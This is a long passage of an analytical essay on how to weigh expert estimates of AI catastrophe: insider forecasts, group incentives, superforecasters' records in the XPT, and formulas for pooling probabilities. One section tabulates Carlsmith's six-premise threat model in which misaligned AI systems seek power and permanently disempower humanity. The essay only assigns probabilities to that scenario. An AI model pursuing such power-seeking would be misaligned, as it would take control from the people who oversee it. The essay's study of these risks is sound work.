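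Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* has his full statement). He later said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about systems that improve themselves, according to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. His figure is at least five times the LEAP experts' median for 2050, although theirs was for a much milder disaster over a much longer period. Some coverage made his claim more extreme by shortening "the next decade" to "this decade".

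Other insiders have given similar or higher estimates. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind at 10% or more. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is vaguer than extinction.

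Insiders have information that other experts lack, because they use models months before release and see how those models behave in tests. CBS News reports that Anthropic had not shared its latest model with testing bodies outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute, so government specialists there couldn't check what its staff had seen. Insiders' advantage covers the capabilities and behaviour of current systems, but not politics or how lethal a catastrophe would be. It also varies from person to person. The publication Transformer reports that some company employees say they have little more access to models than academics do.

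The bigger problem is that nobody has a representative sample of insiders. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts, and admits that people from safety teams are over-represented. Hubinger's estimate is open to the same objection about self-selection as any other alignment researcher's. Coxon is more useful because he built models for a living and then became alarmed, but he is one person and his statement contained no probability. In July, more than 1,300 staff of AI companies signed a letter calling for an international effort to make it possible to slow AI development. But Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, and a person can support such an effort without believing that extinction is likely.

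Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that, in general, the more senior the employees at AI developers, the more concerned they are (reported in Constantin (2026), *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). If senior staff know more, this sounds like stronger evidence that knowledge goes with concern, but early hiring could also explain the pattern. Senior people at Anthropic often joined early, and Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, says the company's early priority was to hire technical people who believed in its mission of developing AI responsibly. They may already have been more worried than later recruits when they joined. The pattern might also differ between companies, since Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake.

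### What each group has to gain

Every group has interests that could distort its estimates, and most have interests that pull in both directions.

| Group | Interest | Direction of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Their field's reputation, funding and freedom from regulation | Lower |
| Machine-learning researchers | Grants and attention for those who move into safety work | Higher |
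| Alignment researchers | Jobs and donations that depend on people taking the risk seriously | Higher |
| Alignment researchers | Sounding sensible to colleagues, journalists and governments | Lower |
| Alignment researchers | Believing that their own work makes a difference | Towards the middle |
| Company staff | Shares that could fall if warnings frighten investors or lead to strict laws | Lower |
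| Company staff | Publicity for a powerful product, and rules that keep out new competitors | Higher |

The most familiar of these is that alignment researchers' jobs depend on the risk. If everyone became convinced that AI was safe, most alignment researchers would need new jobs, while a specialist in speech recognition could carry on as before. But a risk of 20% suits an alignment career better than either 0.1% or 99%, because a researcher who was sure of doom would also have little reason to continue. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk.

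Company staff have far more money at stake than anyone else. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its employees already had $119 billion in paper gains on their options at the end of September, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) puts the average employee's holding at about $44 million, though holdings vary widely. Early employees gained the most, so if senior staff are the most concerned, they also have the most to lose from a law that halted development.

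Warnings may not lower the value of those shares, however. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of the September messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the two companies' share sales. Talk of world-ending power may impress investors, and Anthropic's shares sold for more than the company had first proposed. Nobody can say whether the price would have been higher or lower without the warnings. Marketing is a better explanation for boasts about capability than for Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for controlling what it hopes to build. Hall responded by pleading with investors to stay away.

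Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which gave him a financial reason to be reassuring. In November he called them "blood money" but said he would keep them, then promised a few days later to donate their full value to AI safety organisations (The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026)). This is good evidence that he means what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right, since sincere people are often mistaken.

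The money may also change alignment research outside the companies. Anthropic adds three shares for every one that its longest-serving staff pledge to charity, up to half of their vested holding. Mint says the company has a strong culture of effective altruism, so some of those donations will probably reach alignment organisations. Researchers there would then depend partly on wealth from a company whose products they study, which might make them slower to say that the company should stop.

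Academic machine-learning researchers have less money at stake, and many don't act like industry defenders. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That position seems to go only partly against their own interest, because companies do most frontier development and a slowdown might help universities catch up.

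People can easily think up a motive for any estimate, so comparing the groups' interests can't settle which one is right. The comparison is more useful for identifying opinions that people hold against their own interests. A machine-learning researcher has less to gain from putting the risk at 10% than an alignment researcher does, and about half of the machine-learning researchers who answered ESPAI's risk questions in 2024 gave at least 10%. For the same reason, alignment researchers lowering their estimates would be more reassuring than machine-learning researchers keeping theirs low.

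## Does forecasting skill carry over to AI catastrophe?

Superforecasters are candidates for deference, regardless of what they know about AI, because they gave accurate probabilities for hundreds of other events. Someone who defers to them may hope that the same skill works on AI catastrophe. How much their record should count depends on what those events were, how far ahead they were forecast, and how accurate superforecasters' AI forecasts have been since.

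### How superforecasters qualified

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete at predicting world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, who made more than a million forecasts about some 500 events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues say in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019) that the questions covered pandemics, changes of leader, international negotiations and economic shifts. One question, from September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

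At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If they had only been lucky, most would have fallen back towards the average. Across all volunteers, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were also more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead.

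The skill is therefore real, but it isn't a rare gift. Scott Alexander points out on Slate Star Codex that any contest has a top 2%, and that there is no evidence of a gap between superforecasters and the people just below them. Effort also mattered a great deal. Mellers and colleagues found that how often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy better than any other behaviour, and that a one-hour training course improved accuracy for at least a year. An AI specialist might catch up with practice. Some XPT participants admit they put in little effort, and any superforecasters who did so weren't working in the way that produced their group's earlier record.

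### What a Brier score can measure

IARPA scored forecasts with the original version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) for every possible outcome. Suppose someone in 2016 gave Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of remaining president of Syria until the end of the year and a 40% chance of losing power. He remained, so the forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. If he had lost power, it would have scored (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.72. Mellers and colleagues use this example but print half of each total, which matches a simpler version of the score that counts only one of the two outcomes.

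A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports a score of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts, a quarter lower than the 0.195 for regular forecasters' combined forecasts.

Brier scores are much less informative about rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 2% probability to each of a series of independent dangers and another gives 12%, roughly the two XPT medians for AI catastrophe by 2100. Under the simpler version of the score, the 2% forecaster does better by 0.014 for each danger that doesn't occur and worse by 0.186 for each one that does. If 12% is correct, the 12% forecaster will be ahead by only 0.01 per danger on average, and luck can easily hide a lead that small. The lead would take about 170 dangers to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling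 out chance.

Superforecasters can make finer distinctions than most people, but there is no evidence that they can distinguish between tiny probabilities, such as a 0.38% and a 3% risk of extinction. When Mellers and colleagues rounded superforecasters' answers to the nearest 10 percentage points, the answers became less accurate, so the extra detail contained information. That suggests superforecasters can reliably use about a dozen levels of probability between 0 and 100%.

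### Superforecasters against subject experts

Superforecasters owe much of their reputation to the claim that they beat professional intelligence analysts. In November 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read secret intercepts. People who repeat the claim usually cite a later study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who ran the programme, and his colleagues. Arb, a research consultancy, examined that study and every other comparison it could find in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022).

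Goldstein compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market used by analysts inside the intelligence agencies. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's forecast. The project's best method had an average Brier score of 0.15, about 35% lower than the market's 0.23. But that method was a formula that combined the forecasts of thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. The researchers chose it after seeing which method had worked best.

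The project's volunteers did about as well in their own prediction market as the analysts did in theirs. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Arb concludes that the formula explains part of the 35%, and that nobody knows how well the analysts would have done if the same formula had been applied to their forecasts.

Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work, largely accepts this. In *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, two of its executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, say they have no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Their evidence is indirect: in the following year, a prediction market of only superforecasters was about as accurate as the formula that had beaten the analysts. This makes it plausible that superforecasters would have beaten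 the analysts' market too, but the comparison is between two years with different questions.

Even if forecasters had beaten the analysts directly, they might not have beaten experts on the questions asked. In the discussion of Arb's review, Christian Ruhl, who has co-written a paper on forecasting for governments, pointed out that analysts specialise. For example, someone who knows the politics of the Horn of Africa may have been guessing the price of the rouble.

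The few fairer comparisons found little difference between skilled forecasters and experts. In the study that Arb considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. The only study to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, which is unpublished, found that the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. Arb was 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models, but it reached no similar conclusion about whether they beat experts. It thought there was a 40% chance that expertise brings significant benefits in complex subjects such as machine learning, in which case it might be better to look for competent machine-learning practitioners who enjoy forecasting.

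### The XPT's first accuracy results

The XPT lets us compare superforecasters' forecasts about AI with those of specialists. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on the four AI questions the summary discusses.

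| Question | What it tests | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance by AI, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

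Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this affected all of them. Treating them as a single surprise with a ratio of about 3 would take a reader from 50% to 75% confidence that the experts understood AI progress better. If the results were independent, a reader could multiply the four ratios and favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

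On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts may expect more change in their own subjects than outsiders do, which would make their forecasts more accurate when a technology advances quickly, as AI did, and less accurate when one stalls.

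Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes this as overall parity. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

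Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than belonging to either group did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

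### Were the accurate forecasters less worried?

The Forecasting Research Institute divided XPT participants into four equal groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This comparison therefore doesn't give a good reason to prefer low estimates of AI risk, as it would have if the most accurate participants had given the lowest estimates.

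This undermines the simplest argument for deferring to superforecasters, that people who are good at forecasting consider the risk small. But skill may still matter. Participants were fairly similar in skill, and 38 questions are too few to rank them reliably, so a real but modest relationship could easily have gone undetected. Most of the questions were also unrelated to AI.

A reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that Scott Alexander had named several forecasters with strong results over more than one year, among them Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford. All three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader acknowledged that the sample is tiny and that these forecasters may share a social circle. Still, this evidence from outside the tournament also makes it hard to argue that forecasting skill alone leads people to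 the XPT superforecasters' numbers.

The questions that resolve in 2030 should be more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts gave it 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters only slightly, by 99 to 91.

### Superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI progress

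Four years later, superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members about METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI models can complete reliably, where a task's length is the time a human expert would need. The median superforecaster expected a model to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the public by 2037.

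The groups also forecast the length of the longest tasks on which a model would reach 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and superforecasters predicted it would rise to 3.5 hours and experts to 3.4. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. About four-fifths of the rise that both groups expected by December had already happened, so both probably underestimated progress again.

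When LEAP repeated its question about how much AI will matter, superforecasters raised their answers more than experts did. On a ten-level scale, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the difference between them. Good forecasters should change their minds after an error, and here the superforecasters moved towards a group that had done better on AI in the XPT.

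But their estimates of catastrophe barely changed. In 2026 the median LEAP superforecaster expected AGI in 2047, if it came before 2100 at all, and the median expert expected it in 2050. Yet the superforecasters' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about half the experts'. Slower timelines explained part of the superforecasters' optimism in 2022, but they can't explain much of it now. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what powerful AI would do once it existed, and superforecasters have no scored record on that question.

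### Predicting people is different from predicting events

XPT participants who were better at predicting other people's answers, a skill FRI calls intersubjective accuracy, tended to give lower estimates for AI risk and for every other risk in the tournament, including nuclear weapons and disease.

But a score for predicting other people's estimates doesn't depend on whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasters think the risk is 2%, 20 think it is 20%, and everyone assumes that others think roughly as they do. The 80 will correctly predict a median of about 2%, while the other 20 will predict one that is too high. The high scorers' lower estimates for every risk are therefore what we would expect if typical participants also gave lower estimates.

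Some evidence supports the method. A study of forecasting talent, which Misha Yagudin quotes in the discussion of Arb's review, found that comparing people's estimates with the consensus was a valid way to predict who would be more accurate. This makes sense when the consensus is usually close to the truth, as it often is on short-run political questions. On the XPT's AI benchmarks, however, the consensus was too low, so a forecaster who matched it would also have been too low.

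Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. They also made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. This may well be true of some pessimists, but someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in the 2040s would also make ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones. Without feedback, estimates that are too low also go uncorrected.

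### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six premises

In 2023 Good Judgment had superforecasters review a report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the exercise. Carlsmith had broken the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The superforecasters did the same, so their estimates show which premises they find unlikely, which a single probability of catastrophe would not.

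| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act towards goals | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some of the misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
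| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six are true | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the technology. Multiplying their figures gives a 42% chance that powerful AI is feasible, people have strong incentives to use it and it is hard to align, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they gave only about a 0.5% chance that this situation would lead to existential catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 25%.

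The steps the forecasters found unlikely are the ones closest to their experience. Whether governments and companies would contain a dangerous system before it took over is partly a political question, and they have practised most on political questions. But the governments they forecast in tournaments never faced an opponent that could outplan them. Their 5% estimate for permanent disempowerment may come from good judgment about how institutions respond to threats, or from experience of much weaker threats.

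The 40% on the last premise is different because it is largely a judgment about values. Forecasters can be excellent at predicting events without special insight into whether a future in which humans have lost power would be a catastrophe. Replacing the 40% with Carlsmith's answer would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 1% to about 2.4%.

Such estimates are also unsteady. The superforecasters' six answers multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their stated 1%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a group's combined answers to separate questions need not multiply to its combined answer for the whole, but a reader could quote either figure as the superforecasters' view. They also gave an 80% chance that the systems in Carlsmith's first premise would be feasible by 2070, and a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. Assuming that AGI did exist by 2070, they put the probability of existential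 catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%.

Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to numbers alone, especially on long-run questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does.

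This last reason is sound if his 5% was already an all-things-considered credence. Lowering it again for the same disagreement would then be double counting, and he should move only if the disagreement was larger than he expected. A modest reasoner would find his first reason less satisfactory, since people who disagree are usually unpersuaded by each other's arguments. How much he should have moved therefore depends mainly on whether the superforecasters' record applies to this question.

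### How far the record reaches

The XPT asked superforecasters to forecast 78 years ahead, but their track record is on forecasts about one year ahead. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, has written that there is no evidence anyone can predict geopolitical or economic events ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In his earlier research, the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance at about five years ahead, according to AI Impacts.

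*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* also notes that tournament questions have clear boundaries that real problems lack. To predict whether a president will lose office, for example, a forecaster can look up how often similar presidents have lost office and adjust from there. Volunteers who said they had used such comparison classes did better than those who named other parts of their training, with an average Brier score of 0.17 against 0.26 for the next-best technique. With AI, people disagree about which comparison class to use, as FRI's skeptics and concerned participants did.

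There is some evidence that forecasting skill is general. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others, and a single underlying ability seemed to explain much of the pattern. Habits such as considering opposing evidence and changing one's mind in small steps ought to help with AI too. But every question in that analysis was about geopolitics and resolved quickly, so it is weak evidence about forecasts on a different subject over a much longer period.

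Defenders of superforecasters can reply that no group, including machine-learning researchers and alignment researchers, has a record of predicting extinction, and that the decline Tetlock measured was in experts' forecasts. Critics who dismiss superforecasters because their skill may not extend beyond a few years have no evidence that any other group's skill extends further. Superforecasters also have a documented record on other questions, which is better evidence of good judgment than having no documented record.

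I find this reply convincing against ignoring superforecasters, but it doesn't justify deferring to them alone.

Superforecasters' record is most relevant to predicting how governments and companies would respond to a dangerous AI system. It is least relevant to predicting the speed of AI progress, which the XPT experts forecast better, and the behaviour of systems nobody has built yet.

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director and one of the XPT's organisers, said in an interview that superforecasters may know too little about the subject and that experts may be biased towards thinking the risks are high (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He added that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the figures could be too high or too low. He treats the two sets of numbers as a reference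 point from which people can explain why they are more or less worried, and accepts that "they might both be wrong".

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are another candidate group, because they can earn a forecasting record as people do. Researchers who call a system "superforecaster-level" usually mean that it matches the combined forecasts of a group of skilled people, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, not that it is nearly always right. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that hired forecasters easily beat OpenAI's o3 model, but it bases this on the forecasters' median Brier score across questions, which was 0.0225 against 0.1352 for o3 (lower is better). The forecasters' mean score was 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's figure. A model has since matched superforecasters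 on FRI's benchmark, so a modest reasoner who defers to superforecasters because of their record has a similar reason to consider the models, whose estimates of AI catastrophe are several times higher. The models' record also comes only from questions that have already resolved, which leaves the same doubt about forecasts for 2100. However, models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, and could build a record on unlikely events that no human panel would have time to match.

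## Can a modest reasoner average the groups instead of choosing?

A modest reasoner who can't decide between superforecasters and AI experts can average their estimates, as Lewis's onlooker did with Adam and Beatrice. But anyone who averages must choose a formula, which groups to include and how much weight to give each one. These choices can move the result from about 1% to more than 10%.

### Two formulas

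Linear pooling takes a weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities. If the groups give probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, the result is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Geometric pooling takes a weighted geometric average of the odds, where the odds are o = p ÷ (1 − p). The pooled odds are

O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × …

and O ÷ (1 + O) turns them back into a probability.

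The XPT's median probabilities of AI extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. With equal weights, linear pooling gives (0.38% + 3%) ÷ 2 = 1.69%. Geometric pooling of the odds gives √(0.00381 × 0.0309) = 0.0109, which is a probability of about 1.07%.

The two formulas give more different results when a more worried group is added. The AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 gave a median estimate of 25%, but for a broader outcome that included disempowerment and causes other than AI, so the figure is only illustrative here. With equal weights on all three groups, linear pooling gives about 9.5% and geometric pooling about 3.3%.

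As with averages of individual answers, high estimates dominate the linear result and very low ones can dominate the geometric result. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents geometric pooling as a way to take experts seriously when they give low probabilities. If the superforecasters had said one in a million instead of 0.38%, the linear result for three groups would fall only from 9.5% to 9.3%, but the geometric result would fall from 3.3% to 0.2%.

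*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the conditions under which various formulas for combining probabilities give the right answer. Linear pooling is correct when exactly one of several cases applies and each report gives the probability of the event in one of those cases. A reader might believe, for example, that exactly one group has understood AI risk, without knowing which. Each group's weight is then the probability that its figure is the one to adopt. Equal weights on the three groups therefore mean a one-in-three chance that 25% is the right figure, which is why the average is so high.

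Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, reports the objection that linear pooling gives different answers depending on whether the reader averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose an event occurs that everyone agrees is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Multiplying the odds of the three-group average by ten raises it from 9.5% to 51%. If each group updates first, their figures become 3.7%, 24% and 77%, which average 35%. Geometric pooling gives 25% in either order.

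A reader can fix this by changing the weights. The safety leaders thought the event about three times as likely as the superforecasters did, so its occurrence is some evidence that the safety leaders are the group that understands AI risk. By Bayes' theorem, their weight rises from 33% to 59%, and the average of the updated figures is then also 51%.

Pettigrew also argues for linear pooling on the grounds that, for any other kind of average, there is an alternative that every member of the group would expect to be more accurate. This can matter when people give probabilities for several related outcomes, but it doesn't help choose between 1.07% and 1.69%, because 1.07% is also a linear average, with about 73% of the weight on superforecasters. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives a more practical argument, reporting that linear pooling often outperforms more sophisticated methods because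 those methods tend to overfit.

### Choosing the weights

A linear average of only the superforecasters and the AI experts is 1% if superforecasters get 76% of the weight, and 2% if they get 38%. Geometric pooling gives the same results if superforecasters get 53% and 20% of the weight, respectively. Someone who respects both groups could defend any of these weights, so the average mostly reflects how much the reader trusts each group.

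Even a small weight can strongly affect the average when one group's estimate is much higher than the others. In the three-group linear average, each 4% of weight on the safety leaders contributes one percentage point (4% × 25%). A reader who gave them 4% and split the rest equally between the other two groups would get 2.6%, with more than a third of that coming from the group they trusted least.

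Giving the groups equal weight assumes that they are equally reliable. A reader could instead weight them by past accuracy, but would have to decide whether to count all the resolved XPT questions, on which the groups were about equally accurate, or only the four on AI, on which the experts were more accurate.

Giving each group one weight for the whole question also ignores what its members know best. In *Learning from Others*, Bradley says he would not ask a plumber about health risks or a doctor about drains. He also gives an example in which Anne has observed that A is true, Bob has observed that B is true, and each gives a 10% probability that A and B are both true. Someone who knew both observations would be certain of A and B, but every weighted average of 10% and 10% is 10%.

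The same difficulty arises when groups know about different parts of AI risk. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his report gave overall estimates of 5% and 1%, which average 3%. A reader could instead take Carlsmith's 21% for the three premises about technology and incentives, and the superforecasters' 0.5% for the three about what happens afterwards. Multiplying the two gives 0.1%, a thirtieth of the average and lower than either overall estimate. Dividing the question this way makes sense only if superforecasters know more about how institutions would respond, but averaging the overall estimates ignores any such advantage.

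### Deciding what counts as a group

An equal-weight average also depends on how the reader divides the experts into groups. The reader could combine superforecasters and AI experts because they took part in the same tournament, or AI experts and safety leaders because many of them belong to the same circles. The reader could also ignore groups and weight every respondent equally.

| Grouping | Weight on superforecasters / AI experts / safety leaders | Linear result | Geometric result |
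|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate groups | 33% / 33% / 33% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters and AI experts merged | 25% / 25% / 50% | 13.3% | 5.7% |
| AI experts and safety leaders merged | 50% / 25% / 25% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| Every respondent equal | 50% / 16% / 34% | 9.1% | 2.4% |

The opinions are the same in every row. Splitting a group also changes the result. If the reader split the safety leaders into technical researchers and policy staff, each with a median of 25%, the linear average of the four groups would be 13.3%.

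Counting respondents equally avoids drawing boundaries between groups, but it makes the result depend on how many people each study recruited. For the XPT alone, the linear average becomes 1.03% instead of 1.69%, because three times as many superforecasters as AI experts answered. Adding the 1,489 answers from the latest ESPAI would give machine-learning researchers almost 90% of the total weight.

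### When the groups have read the same arguments

Bradley compares two scientists who run separate experiments with two who run a single experiment together. In both cases, each scientist reports that a claim is highly probable. Goldman's reasoning about experts who copy one another implies that the reports should raise a reader's confidence more if the experiments were separate, but a linear average with fixed weights gives the same probability in both cases.

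Shared arguments also limit how much accuracy a reader gains by adding people. If every pair of people's errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of an average of *n* people is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

where σ is one person's typical error. With a hundred people and a correlation of 0.5, the average has 71% of one person's error, instead of the tenth it would have with independent errors, and no number of extra people can bring that below 70%.

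The groups' errors on AI risk are probably correlated, but the strength of the correlation is unknown. The XPT's superforecasters and experts read the same background material and then debated one another. Many AI experts and safety leaders have also read the same authors for years.

Bradley discusses a proposal to count people who formed their opinions together as one unit in the average, while giving that unit a large weight because discussion made them more competent. This is reasonable, but the reader still has to decide how large the weight should be.

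### Why nobody can fully defer to both groups

Philosophers define deference to an expert formally. Let C be the reader's credence and r the claim that it will rain. The reader fully defers to a forecaster if, for every possible forecast x,

C(r | the forecaster says x) = x

A reader who learns only the forecast should therefore adopt it as their own credence. Suppose the reader wants to defer in this way to each of two forecasters, Al and Bert, and to take a fixed weighted average of their forecasts after learning both. Gallow (2018), in *No one can serve two epistemic masters*, proved that no coherent set of probabilities allows this unless the reader is certain that Al and Bert will agree.

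Suppose two forecasters, Al and Bert, each always say either 1/3 or 2/3, and the reader weights them equally. If Al says 1/3, a reader who defers to Al should have a credence of 1/3. But if Bert said 2/3, the reader plans to average the two forecasts and have a credence of 1/2. If the reader thinks there is a 25% chance that Bert said 2/3, their credence after hearing only Al must be 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1/2 = 3/8. It can equal 1/3 only if the reader thinks there is no chance that Bert disagrees.

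*How to serve two epistemic masters*, a blog post on the result, explains it with extreme forecasts. If Al gives rain a 1% chance, Bert's forecast is more likely to be above 1% than below it, so a reader who plans to average the two forecasts should already put the chance of rain above 1%.

In the general proof, let A be Al's forecast and B be Bert's. A reader who has heard only that A = a must have a credence of a, and must also expect the weighted average of a and B to be a, so their expected value for B must be a. Likewise, a reader who has heard only B must have an expected value for A equal to B. AB, A² and B² therefore all have the same expected value, so the expected value of (A − B)², which is A² − 2AB + B², is zero. Since a square is never negative, A and B must be equal with certainty.

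Suppose a reader of the XPT has seen only the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, is sure that the AI experts said 3%, and plans to weight the two groups equally. The reader should already put the probability at 1.69%, the average of the two, so they are not deferring to the superforecasters.

Switching to geometric pooling doesn't help. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters* (also the title of the blog post), extend the result to every rule that gives an answer strictly between the two forecasts when they differ, as long as the number of possible forecasts is finite. They also show that a reader who uses such a rule can't fully defer to a forecaster whose lowest possible forecast is below the other's lowest, or whose highest is above the other's highest. So if superforecasters might give a lower probability than AI experts ever would, and AI experts might give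 a higher one than superforecasters ever would, a reader who compromises can't fully defer to either group.

A reader can come close to deferring to two forecasters at once if the forecasters rarely disagree. Wroński and Gyenis construct a case in which the reader defers fully to one forecaster and stays within 0.2 percentage points of the other. (They put the chance of disagreement at 40%, but the probabilities in their table add up to 4%.) This helps little with AI extinction, where one group's median was eight times the other's.

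Gallow suggests that the reader could rank the forecasters and let one overrule the other, or defer to neither individually. Ranking them means choosing between them, which the modest reasoner hoped to avoid. Deferring to neither allows averaging, but the reader must accept that they would not adopt either group's number if they heard it alone. In the example with forecasts of 1/3 and 2/3, Gallow gives coherent probabilities for a reader who averages. On hearing only that one forecaster said 1/3, that reader moves to 5/12 rather than 1/3.

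Philosophers disagree about whether this affects Lewis's original example. Bradley, who proved a similar result, applies it only to experts with different information. He leaves open whether equally competent people with the same information should average their credences, as Adam and Beatrice did. Gallow thinks the difficulty arises there too, for anyone who would fully defer to either person after hearing from that person alone. Lewis's onlooker can avoid it by not fully deferring to either person in that situation.

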